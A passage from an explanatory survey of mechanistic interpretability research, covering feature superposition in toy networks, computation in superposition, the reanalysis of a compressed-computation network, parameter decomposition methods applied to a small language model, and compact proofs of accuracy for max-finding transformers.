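| 1 and 2 | 1.31, 1.31, −0.50, −1.62, −0.50 | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19, 0.62, 0.19, −0.50, −0.50 | 0, 0.31, 0, 0, 0 |

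When features 1 and 2, which are neighbours, are active together, the output recovers both intact. When features 1 and 3 are active, the output contains only feature 2, which was absent. The directions for 1 and 3 add up to 0.62 times the direction for 2, so the hidden vector is the same as if feature 2 were active alone with a value of 0.62. No method of reading the hidden vector could distinguish the two cases.

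How much this matters depends on the sparsity. At 90% sparsity, about a fifth of the inputs with any active feature have more than one, compared with 2% at 99% sparsity. Such errors are therefore rare on random inputs, but someone who chooses the inputs can exploit the overlaps. Elhage and colleagues found that as superposition formed, the network became more than three times as vulnerable to small input changes designed to mislead it.

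### Why rarer features allow more storage

In one set of runs, the five features differed in importance. When every feature was always present, the network gave the two most important features a dimension each and did not store the others. At 80% sparsity, it stored four features as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon. With 20 features and five dimensions, the less important features entered superposition first as sparsity increased, and the most important ones entered last. A network without the final ReLU stored only the five most important features at every sparsity level.

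To explain the difference, Elhage and colleagues split the loss according to how many features are active. At high sparsity, the inputs with one active feature matter most. Adding up the losses for each feature active alone, with value 1, gives

Σᵢ *I*ᵢ(1 − ReLU(‖*W*ᵢ‖² + *b*ᵢ))² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ *I*ⱼ ReLU(*W*ᵢ · *W*ⱼ + *b*ⱼ)².

The sum on the left falls as the network represents more features. The sum on the right is the penalty for interference, and negative overlaps add nothing to it because of the ReLU. Without a ReLU, a negative overlap adds as much as a positive one, and the network never gains anything by representing more features than there are dimensions.

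The smallest example has two features and one dimension. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works it out for features that are either 0 or 1 and are present with probability *p*. If the two directions are 1 and −1, then *h* = *x*₁ − *x*₂, and the network recovers the features as ReLU(*h*) and ReLU(−*h*). This is correct unless both features are present, in which case *h* = 0 and both outputs are 0. The expected loss is 2*p*². A network that stores one feature and always outputs 0 for the other has an expected loss of *p*, so sharing the dimension is better whenever *p* is below one half. If the extra feature has a lower importance *I*, the losses become (1 + *I*)*p*² and *Ip*, and sharing is better when *p* < *I*/(1 + *I*). For a feature one tenth as important as the other, sharing is therefore better only if each is present less than about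 9% of the time.

Elhage and colleagues mapped how a network handles two features in one dimension, varying the sparsity and making the extra feature between a tenth and ten times as important as the other. In the resulting phase diagram, the network ignores the extra feature in one region, stores both features in another, and stores only the extra feature in a third. The boundaries between these regions looked sharp. Calculating the loss for each arrangement gave the same result, because the best arrangement changes abruptly where two loss curves cross.

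Tom McGrath, in a comment that Elhage and colleagues published with the paper, solved the case without biases exactly and found that some of the change is gradual. He also found another arrangement, for important features that are often present, in which both features share a direction and the network stores a blend of them. Redwood Research later reproduced the diagrams and found that they look quite different with other activation functions.

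### Pairs, triangles and pentagons

To see how networks arrange many equally important features, Elhage and colleagues trained them on 400 features with 30 dimensions. They measured how much of a dimension each feature gets by

*D*ᵢ = ‖*W*ᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (*Ŵ*ᵢ · *W*ⱼ)²,

where *Ŵ*ᵢ is *W*ᵢ rescaled to length one and the sum includes feature *i* itself. A feature with no overlaps gets 1. In the pentagon each feature gets 1/(1 + 2 × 0.31² + 2 × 0.81²), or about 2/5, which makes sense because five features share two dimensions.

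As sparsity rose, these shares didn't fall smoothly but clustered at a few fractions, each belonging to a regular shape:

| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Share per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

Opposite pairs persisted over an especially wide range of sparsity. Such small shapes can fill a space of 30 dimensions because the features form groups at right angles to each other, so each feature interferes only with the few others in its group. Several of the shapes are also solutions to the Thomson problem, the problem of how electrons that repel each other would spread out on a sphere. The interference term in the loss acts like a repulsion between directions.

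The shapes are probably the least general result. Elhage and colleagues thought them almost "too elegant to be true" and suspected they were partly specific to this toy model. Shi and colleagues report that a related toy model with a quadratic loss tends to form one large group of overlapping features instead of several small shapes. Even in the original model, the pentagon distorts if one feature becomes rarer than the others. The directions of the other four move towards it, and if it becomes rare enough, the pentagon collapses into two opposite pairs and the network no longer stores the rare feature.

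### Storing training examples in place of features

These networks trained on an unlimited supply of random inputs. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) trained the same kind of network on a fixed set of inputs. Each input had 10,000 features at 99.9% sparsity and was rescaled to length one. The network had two hidden dimensions.

With few training examples, the feature directions were scattered untidily, but the hidden vectors of the training examples formed a regular polygon with one corner for each example. The network had memorised whole examples, storing them in superposition much as the earlier networks stored features. This memorisation doesn't help with new inputs. With several thousand examples, five of the features formed a pentagon and the network largely ignored the other 9,995. For training sets between these sizes, neither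 the feature directions nor the hidden vectors showed a clear structure.

In this middle range, the error on new inputs rose with more training data before it fell again, a pattern called double descent. Double descent often accompanies wrong labels in the training data, but this data had none because the correct output is the input itself. The change from memorising to generalising resembles the one in the network that adds modulo 113, except that here it came with more data rather than longer training.

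Others reproduced the pattern, but not the exact numbers. Marius Hobbhahn, who helped to solve Casper's challenges, found double descent with a tenth as many features and in several other settings. In a comment published by Henighan and colleagues, Adam Jermyn reports that his networks needed about 20,000 examples to store general features, compared with about 5,000 for the original networks. Neither side could explain the difference. Jermyn also tested what sets the threshold. Stronger weight decay did not move it, but networks trained at very different sparsities all switched to storing general features once each feature had appeared roughly ten times in the training set. Repetition can also cause a network to keep a memorised example. In one run, an example that appeared five times in a set of 30,000 took the place of one of the five features.

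### Why neurons become hard to read

The toy network's hidden layer has no ReLU, so like the residual stream it has no preferred axes. Elhage and colleagues therefore also trained networks with a ReLU on the hidden layer, using ten features and five neurons. When features were common, each neuron represented one feature. As features became rarer, neurons began to represent several, and at some sparsities the same network contained both monosemantic and polysemantic neurons.

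If there are more features than neurons, some neurons must respond to more than one feature, so a single neuron's activation can be ambiguous. If the pentagon's two dimensions were neurons and feature 1 lay along the first neuron's axis, an activation of 0.31 in that neuron could come from feature 2, feature 5 or a weak feature 1. Telling them apart would require the second neuron, whose activation would be 0.95, −0.95 or 0 respectively. A researcher who didn't know the five directions would have to find them among all the possible combinations of the two neurons, without knowing how many to look for.

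Some polysemantic neurons also look monosemantic. In networks that compute with their superposed features, Elhage and colleagues found many neurons with a large weight for one feature and small weights for others. The main feature causes nearly all of such a neuron's strongest activations, and the others show up only in its weaker ones. Researchers had already seen this in language models, so the inputs that activate a neuron most can give a false impression of what it does.

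Interference also makes weights misleading. Shi and colleagues describe 2025 work by Olah and colleagues on connections between features in different layers. The calculated strength of a connection between two features includes contributions from every feature whose direction overlaps with either of them. In a small language model, real connections and interference were similar in size, so ignoring the small values would not separate them. Elhage and colleagues saw these difficulties as an obstacle to AI safety, because showing that a network will never behave in a certain way may require a complete list of its features. Without superposition, a list of the network's neurons could serve that purpose.

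Some researchers design networks to discourage superposition, but the main response has been to use sparse autoencoders to find the hidden directions after training. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to reconstruct another network's activations by adding up a few directions from a large set, and researchers hope that each direction is a feature. On artificial data with known features, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge recovered the right directions almost exactly, and others have since trained autoencoders with millions of directions on language models. More recent results, reviewed by Shi and colleagues, are less encouraging. In 2025, Cui and colleagues showed that, in the cases they analysed, even an optimal autoencoder recovers the true features only under strict conditions on sparsity. In 2026, Korznikov and colleagues found that autoencoders whose directions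 had barely moved from their random starting values scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several standard tests. An autoencoder may also split one feature into several, or use only a specialised direction in some cases where a general one should also be active. The method also treats every feature as a single direction, but Engels and colleagues found language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle.

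### Objections and replies

The toy features are independent of each other, unlike those in real data. Fur and ears, for example, tend to appear together in photographs of animals. Elhage and colleagues tested the effect of such correlations by training networks on features that were active on the same inputs. The directions of these features ended up at right angles to each other when there was room and side by side when there wasn't. Six features in three linked pairs formed a hexagon with partners next to each other, but when the features were common, each pair merged into one direction. Features that never occurred together tended to point in opposite directions. So superposition doesn't require independent features, but correlations change how the features are arranged. Shi and colleagues cite work by Prieto and colleagues (2026), who report that correlated features can help to reconstruct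 one another. Some of the interference between such features is then useful information rather than noise. The networks in that work formed clusters and rings like those in language models.

The objection that the experimenter chose the features is harder to answer. A toy network only has to reproduce a list of features it is given, whereas a real network's features depend on its task, and researchers can guess them wrongly. For example, Martin Wattenberg and colleagues trained a transformer on random games of Othello, but could not use a linear formula to read from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Olah suggested that the network might use other features. Nanda then found directions in the activations that represent whether each square belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. This supports the idea that features are directions, but not the idea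 that a network has more features than dimensions.

The evidence for superposition in language models is less direct. Shi and colleagues cite a study by Gurnee and colleagues (2023), who found neurons in early layers that respond to a particular compound word and to unrelated phrases. Adding up the activations of three such neurons picked out one compound word almost perfectly. Superposition would produce this pattern, but Gurnee and colleagues didn't count the features or show that they outnumber the neurons.

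Polysemantic neurons aren't proof of superposition either, because they can arise when there is no shortage of dimensions. Two features at right angles can each have their own neuron, but if we rotate both directions by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features, though the directions are still at right angles. Training can also produce polysemantic neurons in networks with at least as many neurons as features, according to work by Lecomte and colleagues (2024) that Shi and colleagues describe. The random initial weights sometimes favoured the same neuron for several features, and noise or a penalty that encourages sparse activations then kept them together.

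Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition by the features, not the neurons. The features' directions must overlap, and each feature must be readable with little error. Researchers can confirm that the toy networks meet this definition because they know the directions and can measure the errors. In these networks, a shortage of dimensions is enough to produce polysemantic neurons. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has yet measured how many of a trained model's polysemantic neurons result from such a shortage and how many have other causes.

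## Computing more functions than there are neurons: a toy model that was misread

Most of the networks that Elhage and colleagues trained on invented features only had to store the features and reproduce them. Networks with real tasks also have to compute new features from old ones, often with nonlinear functions, such as whether a text is both in French and about a dog. If few inputs are active at once, a layer can compute more of these functions than it has neurons, which is called computation in superposition. Researchers have proved that this can work but have found few small networks that learn to do it. Elhage and colleagues trained one that output the absolute values of its features, using neurons that several features shared. Another network seemed to compute in superposition, but its success turned out to have a different cause.

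### Half a million ANDs from 10,000 neurons

AND is one of the simplest nonlinear functions. It outputs 1 if both inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. A single ReLU neuron can compute it, as ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1). Computing the AND of every pair of 1,000 inputs this way would take 499,500 neurons, one for each pair. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues showed in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) that far fewer are enough if only a few inputs are ever active at the same time.

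They connect each neuron to a random subset of the inputs, with weights of 1 and a bias of −1. A neuron's activation is then one less than the number of active inputs in its subset, or 0 if none are active. To find out whether inputs A and B are both active, they average the activations of all the neurons connected to both.

Suppose there are 10,000 neurons, and each input has a one-in-ten chance of belonging to any given neuron's subset. About 100 neurons then have both A and B. Their average depends on which inputs are active:

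| Active inputs | The 100 neurons for A and B | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | All of them output 1 | 1 |
| A and C | About 10 also have C and output 1 | 0.1 |
| C and D | About one also has both C and D and outputs 1 | 0.01 |

A cut-off at one half gives the right answer in each case. Each neuron has about 100 inputs in its subset, so it helps compute the ANDs of nearly 5,000 pairs.

The method fails when many inputs are active. If A and ten other inputs are active but B is not, each of the 100 neurons outputs the number of those ten that are in its subset, which is 1 on average. The reading is then the same as if only A and B were active. Sparse inputs prevent this because they seldom activate these neurons when A and B are not both active, and averaging over many neurons reduces the effect of the few that do activate.

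Hänni and colleagues proved that the required number of neurons grows very slowly with the number of inputs, *m*. It is proportional to (log *m*)⁸/ε², where ε is the largest error allowed in any reading, provided that the number of active inputs stays below a fixed limit. If the inputs are themselves in superposition, their theorem gives roughly √*m*/ε² neurons, ignoring logarithmic factors, though the paper's abstract gives the larger figure *m*^(2/3). These formulas describe what happens as *m* becomes very large. Shi and colleagues note that for a million inputs, (log₂ *m*)⁸ is already about 25 billion, so the theorem is a poor guide to the size of a practical network.

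In a network with many layers, the small errors in each reading would accumulate, so Hänni and colleagues alternate the computing layers with layers that push each reading back towards 0 or 1. They also proved that in a sufficiently wide layer with random, untrained weights, a suitable weighted sum of the neurons can recover any of the ANDs. Finding an AND in a network's activations is therefore no evidence that the network learned to compute it or uses it.

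### Why computing takes more room than storing

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, looked for the smallest network that could do such computations. They considered an architecture whose weights can be set to compute any list of *m*′ ANDs, with both the inputs and the outputs in superposition.

Part of their answer is a counting argument. The same *m*′ ANDs can appear in *m*′! different orders, and each order needs different weights. The weights must therefore hold at least log₂(*m*′!) bits, or roughly *m*′ log₂ *m*′. For a million ANDs, this is about 18.5 million bits. At 8 bits per weight, the network needs 2.3 million weights, which would fill a square matrix about 1,520 neurons wide.

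For a fixed number of layers and bits per weight, the minimum number of neurons is proportional to √(*m*′ log *m*′). Adler and Shavit proved that a similar limit holds even if the network may give wrong answers on some inputs. They also constructed a network that needs only slightly more neurons, proportional to √*m*′ · log *m*′. A layer of *n* neurons can therefore compute at most about *n*²/log *n* features in this sense, whereas the number it can store grows exponentially with *n*.

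The all-pairs network of Hänni and colleagues does not violate this limit, even though it computes about *m*²/2 ANDs with far fewer than *m* neurons. The limit applies to an architecture that must be able to perform any task of a certain kind, whereas this network performs one fixed task. The neuron count also leaves out the weights that read off each AND, and those weights select the particular pair.

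Neither theory shows that training finds such solutions. Adler and Shavit's construction gives each output a group of neurons that it shares with other outputs, and sends the relevant inputs to those neurons. According to Shi and colleagues, Adler and others later found signs of this arrangement in the weights of small networks trained to compute ANDs.

### A network that recognises names

In 2026, two researchers built a small network by hand to compute in superposition, then compared it with a trained one. The task was to decide whether a first and last name form the name of one of eight famous athletes.

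The hand-built network has six neurons. Each has a list of four athletes and activates if it receives both a first name and a last name from its list. Every athlete is on three of the lists, so "Peyton Manning" activates three neurons. The false combinations "Peyton Ruth" and "Babe Jordan" activate two and zero. The network outputs yes if three neurons are active. With this scheme, 64 athletes would need only 12 neurons.

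The trained network also had six neurons, but only a few worked like this. Others formed pairs that used a kind of subtraction. Suppose Babe scores 1 and Ruth −1, while Peyton scores 2 and Manning −2. Correct names add up to zero, but "Peyton Ruth" adds up to 1. One neuron detects positive sums, its partner detects negative ones, and activity in either counts against the name. Stander and colleagues found that networks that combine permutations also use matching values that cancel.

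Two such neurons can check any number of names, as long as no two people share a first or last name. They don't need superposition because the task requires only one answer. They give zero for both Babe Ruth and Peyton Manning, so a network that had to identify the athlete would need more than these two neurons.

### Fifty neurons and a hundred outputs

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) uses a task in which every function has its own output, which rules out that kind of shortcut. The network receives 100 numbers between −1 and 1, most of them zero, and should output *x* + ReLU(*x*) for each number *x*.

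The network first multiplies the input by a fixed random matrix, which gives each of the 100 numbers its own direction in a 1,000-dimensional residual stream. These directions are nearly orthogonal unit vectors. A layer of 50 ReLU neurons reads from the stream and adds its output back. The network then reads each answer along the direction of the corresponding input. The stream carries *x* from input to output, so it seems the neurons only have to supply ReLU(*x*) for all 100 inputs.

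A simple solution is to give 50 inputs a neuron each and ignore the others. The trained network had a lower loss than this, and each of its neurons contributed to several outputs. Braun and colleagues concluded that it was performing more computations than it had neurons. However, they suspected that its solution might depend less on sparse inputs than computation in superposition should, so they used a separate term, compressed computation.

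### The second job in the target

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, found that the neurons had another job. Let *E* be the embedding matrix, *A* the matrix with which the neurons read from the stream, and *B* the one with which they write to it. The network's output is

*E*ᵀ(*Ex* + *B* ReLU(*AEx*)) = *E*ᵀ*Ex* + *P* ReLU(*Qx*), where *P* = *E*ᵀ*B* and *Q* = *AE*.

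Training makes this as close as possible to *x* + ReLU(*x*). Subtracting the output from the target gives the error:

*x* + ReLU(*x*) − *E*ᵀ*Ex* − *P* ReLU(*Qx*) = [ReLU(*x*) + *Mx*] − *P* ReLU(*Qx*), where *M* = *I* − *E*ᵀ*E*

and *I* is the identity matrix. The original network is therefore equivalent to a plain layer of 50 neurons, without embedding or residual stream, that learns the target ReLU(*x*) + *Mx*.

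The mixing matrix *M* is nonzero because the 100 directions are not exactly at right angles. Two random directions in 1,000 dimensions typically have a dot product of about ±1/√1,000, or ±0.03. An input of 1 therefore leaks about ±0.03 into each of the other 99 outputs through the residual stream. The neurons can lower the loss by correcting these leaks, and *M* describes the corrections.

To judge the network's success, Bhagat and colleagues worked out the loss of the simple solution on the clean target, ReLU(*x*). For an input that the network ignores, the error is zero if *x* is negative and *x* if it is positive. With *x* spread evenly between −1 and 1, the average squared error is

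½ ∫ ReLU(*x*)² d*x* = ½ × ⅓ = 0.1667, with *x* running from −1 to 1.

The other half of the inputs have no error, so the average error is 0.0833 over the times when an input is active.

One might expect the mixing term to make the task harder. If the network left the leaks uncorrected, they would add about 99 × 0.001 × ⅓ = 0.033 to the loss. But in the experiments, the network did better than 0.0833 on sparse inputs only when the mixing term was there:

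| Mixing matrix *M* | Loss on sparse inputs |
|---|---|
| Taken from the embedding | Below 0.0833, as in the original network |
| Random numbers of a similar size | Also below 0.0833 |
| Zero | Not below 0.0833 |
| Nonzero at first, then zero in further training | Returns to 0.0833 at once |
| Random numbers of increasing size | Falls until their typical size is about 0.03, then rises |

If the neurons were computing 100 ReLUs in superposition, they should also beat the simple solution when *M* is zero, because the task is then just to compute those ReLUs. The fourth experiment rules out the possibility that the mixing term merely helps training find a good solution that would work without it.

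The original reading was an understandable mistake. When Bhagat and colleagues activated one input at a time, each produced a similar response at its own output, though the response was weaker than it should have been. Judging by those responses alone, the network seems to compute 100 imperfect ReLUs.

With denser inputs, the networks could beat 0.0833 even without mixing, by giving half of the inputs a neuron each and using the weights to add a roughly constant amount to the other outputs. This helped because a constant is a better guess than zero for an output that is often positive.

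Bhagat and colleagues couldn't fully explain how the mixing helps the network. They found that the neurons read and write mostly within a 50-dimensional space, made up of the directions that *M* stretches without reversing. They also built weights by hand by factoring *M* into two matrices, one of them without negative entries. The resulting network had a loss below 0.0833 and responded similarly to the size of *M*, but it had a higher loss and fewer near-zero weights than the trained network. Shi and colleagues note that the experiments were single runs without error bars, but the zero-mixing result is still hard to reconcile with the original interpretation.

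### Getting the network to share its neurons

Removing the mixing term makes the test clean, but training then finds the simple solution. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, changed this by minimising the fourth power of the errors instead of the square. Stefan Heimersheim, who had helped to solve Casper's challenges, also co-wrote both the original paper and the reanalysis.

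Suppose the network can either ignore one feature, with an error of 1, or share its neurons and make an error of 0.4 on each of ten outputs. With squared errors, the loss is 1 for ignoring the feature and 10 × 0.16 = 1.6 for sharing. With fourth powers, the loss for ignoring it is still 1, but the loss for sharing falls to 10 × 0.0256 = 0.256. Changing from squares to fourth powers therefore favours many small errors over a few large ones.

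The network trained this way handled all 100 inputs about equally well. Each input activates a particular set of five to seven neurons, called its codeword, and each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords. Nearly all the input weights are close to 0.34 if the neuron is in the input's codeword and close to −0.02 if it isn't. The output weights roughly reverse the input weights. This arrangement resembles the random subsets of Hänni and colleagues, although the task is different.

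To test the account, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved the activations produced by one input to the neurons in another input's codeword. In every pair of inputs with codewords of equal length, the strongest output then belonged to the second input. They also rebuilt the network from the codewords and three numbers: an input weight for neurons in the codeword, one for neurons outside it, and a scale for the output weights. Its loss was 1.13 times the trained network's. The simple solution's loss was about 28 times as high. They could not fully explain why the trained weights vary around those numbers, or why the variation improves the result.

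Sharing neurons also causes errors, because an active input leaks into other outputs. The network limits these leaks by making all its responses too small. According to Shi and colleagues, the outputs rise by only about 0.81 for each unit they should rise. The result is strong evidence for computation in superposition in this network, but it depends on an unusual loss that language models don't use.

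### Splitting the weights into parts

Braun and colleagues had designed the 50-neuron network to test parameter decomposition, which splits a trained network's weights into simple parts so that the network needs only a few of them for any one input. Parameter decomposition is the main alternative to redesigning networks to make them easier to read, because it works on networks that already exist. Sparse autoencoders also work on existing networks, but they don't explain how the weights compute with the directions the autoencoders find.

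For example, the toy network that stores five features in two dimensions has a weight matrix with five columns, one for each feature. When only feature 3 is active, setting the other four columns to zero would hardly change the network's output. The matrix is the sum of five simpler matrices, each with one of the original columns and zeros elsewhere, and each input needs only the matrices for its active features.

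For a network where nobody knows the parts, Braun and colleagues developed Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD). It starts with a fixed number of candidate parts, each with a value for every weight in the network, and adjusts them by training. The training combines three aims:

1. The parts must add up to the network. If θ is the list of the network's weights and *P*₁, *P*₂ and so on are the parts, a penalty applies to the squared difference between θ and the sum of the parts.
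2. A few parts must be enough for any input. The method estimates from gradients how much each part affects the output, keeps the parts with the largest effects, and runs the network with only those. A penalty applies if this changes the output.
3. Each part must be simple. The simplest nonzero matrix has rank one, which means that it reads from one direction and writes to one direction. A penalty on the strengths of these connections pushes each part towards using as few of them as possible.

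All three are necessary. Without the first, the parts could reproduce the network's outputs by a different method. Without the second, there would be no reason for different parts to handle different inputs. Without the third, the whole network could count as a single part.

On the network with five features in two dimensions, the method recovered the directions of the five columns almost perfectly. The recovered columns had an average cosine similarity of 0.998 with the true ones, where 1 means the same direction, though they were about 11% too short. In a larger version, with 40 features in ten dimensions, the similarity was 0.996. Singular value decomposition, a standard way to split a matrix, can't find more parts than there are dimensions, so it could have found at most two in the smaller network and ten in the larger one. But the smaller case was delicate, and the method worked there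 only after Braun and colleagues changed how they estimated the effects.

In the compressed-computation network, the method found a part for each of the 100 inputs. When Braun and colleagues removed half of the parts, the output changed little if they kept those for the active inputs, but the error was much larger if those were among the parts removed. Some parts also helped compute the output for a second input. This happened more often in a third test, in which the 50 neurons were split between two layers.

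The reanalysis makes the last two tests harder to interpret. They were meant to check the method against known mechanisms, the 100 separate ReLU computations. But the network also learned to correct leaks between inputs, and its advantage over the simple solution depends on these corrections. Nobody fully knows how it makes them, so it is unclear whether one part per input is the right decomposition. The same doubt applies to the two-layer network, which had the same kind of embedding and residual stream. The tests still show that the method can separate weights by input when the inputs share neurons, and the feature-storage tests are unaffected. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim plan to use their network, whose mechanism they largely understand, as a replacement test case.

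### From toy networks to a language model

APD needs a lot of memory because every part is as large as the whole network. Its successor, Stochastic Parameter Decomposition (SPD), splits each weight matrix separately into rank-one pieces, which take much less memory. SPD also trains a second network to predict how important each piece is for a given input, whereas APD estimates importance from gradients.

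Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended this approach to a complete, though small, language model. Their method, adVersarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD), writes each weight matrix as

*W* = Σ *u*ᵢ*v*ᵢᵀ + Δ.

Each piece reads along the direction *v*ᵢ and writes along *u*ᵢ, and Δ is the part of the matrix that the pieces leave out. The pieces can outnumber the matrix's rows or columns, which allows for superposition. One penalty keeps Δ small.

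For every token in a text, the second network gives each piece an importance *g* between 0 and 1. Setting the piece to any strength from *g* to 1 should leave the model's predictions unchanged. It should therefore be possible to remove a piece with *g* = 0 completely or in part, while a piece with *g* = 1 has to stay as it is. Another penalty keeps the importances low, so that few pieces count as necessary.

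To enforce these claims, training repeatedly weakens the pieces within the permitted limits and penalises any change in the predictions. It sometimes chooses the strengths at random and sometimes searches for the combination that changes the predictions most. This search is the main addition to SPD. A fifth term discourages pieces that are important for many inputs, since such a piece may combine two unrelated jobs.

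The search for damaging combinations matters because two pieces can cancel each other's effect. Suppose one piece adds 3 to a logit and another subtracts 3. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, so a method that only removes all the supposedly unimportant pieces together might discard them both. Removing only one shifts the logit by 3 and shows that the network uses it.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters, trained on ordinary text. They split 24 weight matrices, leaving out the embedding and unembedding. They allowed 38,912 pieces, of which 9,972 remained in use. The second network assigned some importance to an average of 205 of those 9,972 pieces (2.1%) at each token.

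The original model's loss on new text was 2.71. The loss of the decomposed model, without the leftover Δ, depends on which pieces remain:

| Pieces in use | Loss | Share of the original training needed to reach this loss |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant pieces weakened at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only pieces with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

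When only the pieces marked as important remain, the model predicts text about as well as the original did after roughly a tenth of its training. The losses look close together because language models improve slowly late in training.

Bushnaq and colleagues measured the damage from the worst combinations by KL divergence, which is 0 if two sets of predicted probabilities are the same. The divergence was 0.83 after a search of 20 steps and 25 after 160 steps. They concede that the decomposition is "clearly not at all robust" to searches of that length, but argue that complete robustness isn't necessarily desirable. Still, such a large divergence means that some pieces with low importance matter in combination, so the list of important pieces is not a full account of what the model uses.

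Many of the pieces have recognisable roles. One activates on punctuation, spaces and similar tokens, and another on joining words such as "and" and "but". The method can also find computations spread across several components. Like many language models, this one attends to the previous token. One head in its second layer does this most clearly, but Bushnaq and colleagues found a pair of pieces that produces the pattern in several heads at once. Removing one of the two greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing most other pieces of the same kind had little effect. As a proof of concept, they also edited the weights by hand to change how the model predicts emotions.

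Bushnaq and colleagues compared VPD with transcoders, networks that learn to imitate an MLP layer using many units, only a few of which are active at a time. When given more units, transcoders used more of them, mostly by splitting features into narrower ones. VPD kept using 6,500 to 7,000 pieces as the number available increased eightfold. It also kept the loss lower for a given number of active pieces, but this advantage disappeared when both methods were trained and compared on the same objectives. A language model rated VPD's pieces about as coherent as the units of ordinary transcoders, provided that it ignored pieces with very low importance.

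### A cheaper way to split the weights

In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) question whether the additional training is worthwhile. Their method approximates each weight matrix by the product of two matrices whose entries are mostly zero. Each component then reads from and writes to only a few places, and the method doesn't require training a second network.

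When Yan and colleagues replaced one matrix at a time in GPT-2 and several larger models, their method matched the accuracy of transcoders and other trained methods with less than 1% of the data. The original VPD didn't match the models' predictions closely enough for them to include it in their comparison of circuits, so they used a modified version. These results come from the developers of a competing method, and Bushnaq and colleagues didn't design VPD to replace one matrix. Yan and colleagues also had to do further training to replace all of GPT-2's attention and MLP matrices at once, because the small errors in each matrix add up.

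Both methods avoid the extra computation needed to train a network to be readable from the start. Yan and colleagues cite an estimate that training a language model with nearly all its weights at zero takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as training an equally capable ordinary one. The advantage of the sparse model is that researchers can read the network itself, whereas a decomposition of an ordinary model can leave out something the model uses.

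## Finding the largest and second-largest number: explanations tested by the accuracy they predict

The most demanding way to test an explanation of a network is to deduce the network's accuracy from it. Researchers have tried this mainly on networks that find the largest or second-largest number in a list.

### Proving a minimum accuracy

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 transformers, each with a different random seed, to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each transformer had one attention head and no MLP layer. On average, they were right for 99.92% of the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible lists.

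In every network, the head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Adding 1 to a number multiplies its attention by about 3.4 relative to the others, so even in the list 60, 59, 59, 59, the 60 gets 53% of the attention. The order of the numbers hardly matters. Copying works reliably for numbers from about 7 upwards, and only about 0.01% of lists contain no number that large.

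The simplest way to prove how accurate such a network is is to run it on every possible list and count the right answers. This gives the exact accuracy without any knowledge of how the network works, but it takes about 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) arithmetic operations, and each additional number in the list would multiply the work by more than 64. Gross and colleagues could use this method only on lists of up to four numbers.

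Their explanation allows a much shorter proof. Take the list 5, 9, 20, 12. The head's output is a mixture of what it copies from each number, and a mixture of 5 and 9 can't favour a wrong answer more than the worse of the two would alone. So if the network gives the right answer for all the simpler lists that replace such a mixture with a single number, such as 5, 5, 20, 12 and 9, 9, 20, 12, it must also give the right answer for the original. The proof only needs to cover lists with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. It also assumes the worst possible order, which weakens the result only slightly because order hardly matters.

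Still shorter proofs use more of the explanation. Since small numbers get little attention, a proof can treat all numbers well below the largest as a single worst case. Gross and colleagues tried 102 strategies on every network, including these:

| Strategy | Guaranteed accuracy (average) | Operations | Unexplained quantities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try every list | 99.92% | 2⁴⁷ | 2³⁰ |
| Check lists with up to three different numbers | 95.3% | 2²⁵ | 2¹⁴ |
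| Also treat much smaller numbers as one worst case | 70.2% | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |

The last column counts the numbers someone would still have to look up to describe the network's behaviour fully, assuming the proof is right about the network's structure. Trying every list explains nothing, so its count includes all 64 logits for each of the 64⁴ lists, or 2³⁰ numbers. Proofs that explain more are shorter but give weaker guarantees.

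Gross and colleagues didn't fully understand the parts of the proof that they couldn't shorten. For example, they knew that the head copies numbers, but not how its matrices do this with fewer dimensions than there are numbers. They therefore had to multiply the matrices out.

### How small errors add up

The guarantees get weaker because a proof must assume the worst case for everything the explanation leaves out. Gross and colleagues compare this to an ablation that sets the unexplained parts to their most damaging values instead of their means.

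A proof can guarantee less accuracy than a network has, even when it uses the exact worst case for every part. Suppose one part of a network adds *y* to the right answer's lead and another subtracts *y*, where *y* lies between 0 and 10. The two always cancel, but their separate worst cases are 0 and −10, so a proof that adds these together can't rule out that the right answer is 10 behind. Gross and colleagues avoided much of this error by moving whatever depends only on the shared quantity from one part to the other before finding the worst cases. Without this step, their proof would have guaranteed an accuracy of only 34.9% instead of 70.2%.

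Gross and colleagues had no such remedy for errors without a pattern. The head's attention scores come from a product of several matrices. One direction in this product, which represents the size of the number, is about 620 times as strong as the next, so reducing the whole product to that direction causes only a small error. But when they simplified the matrices individually and allowed for the worst combination of the errors, the limit they could prove was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless.

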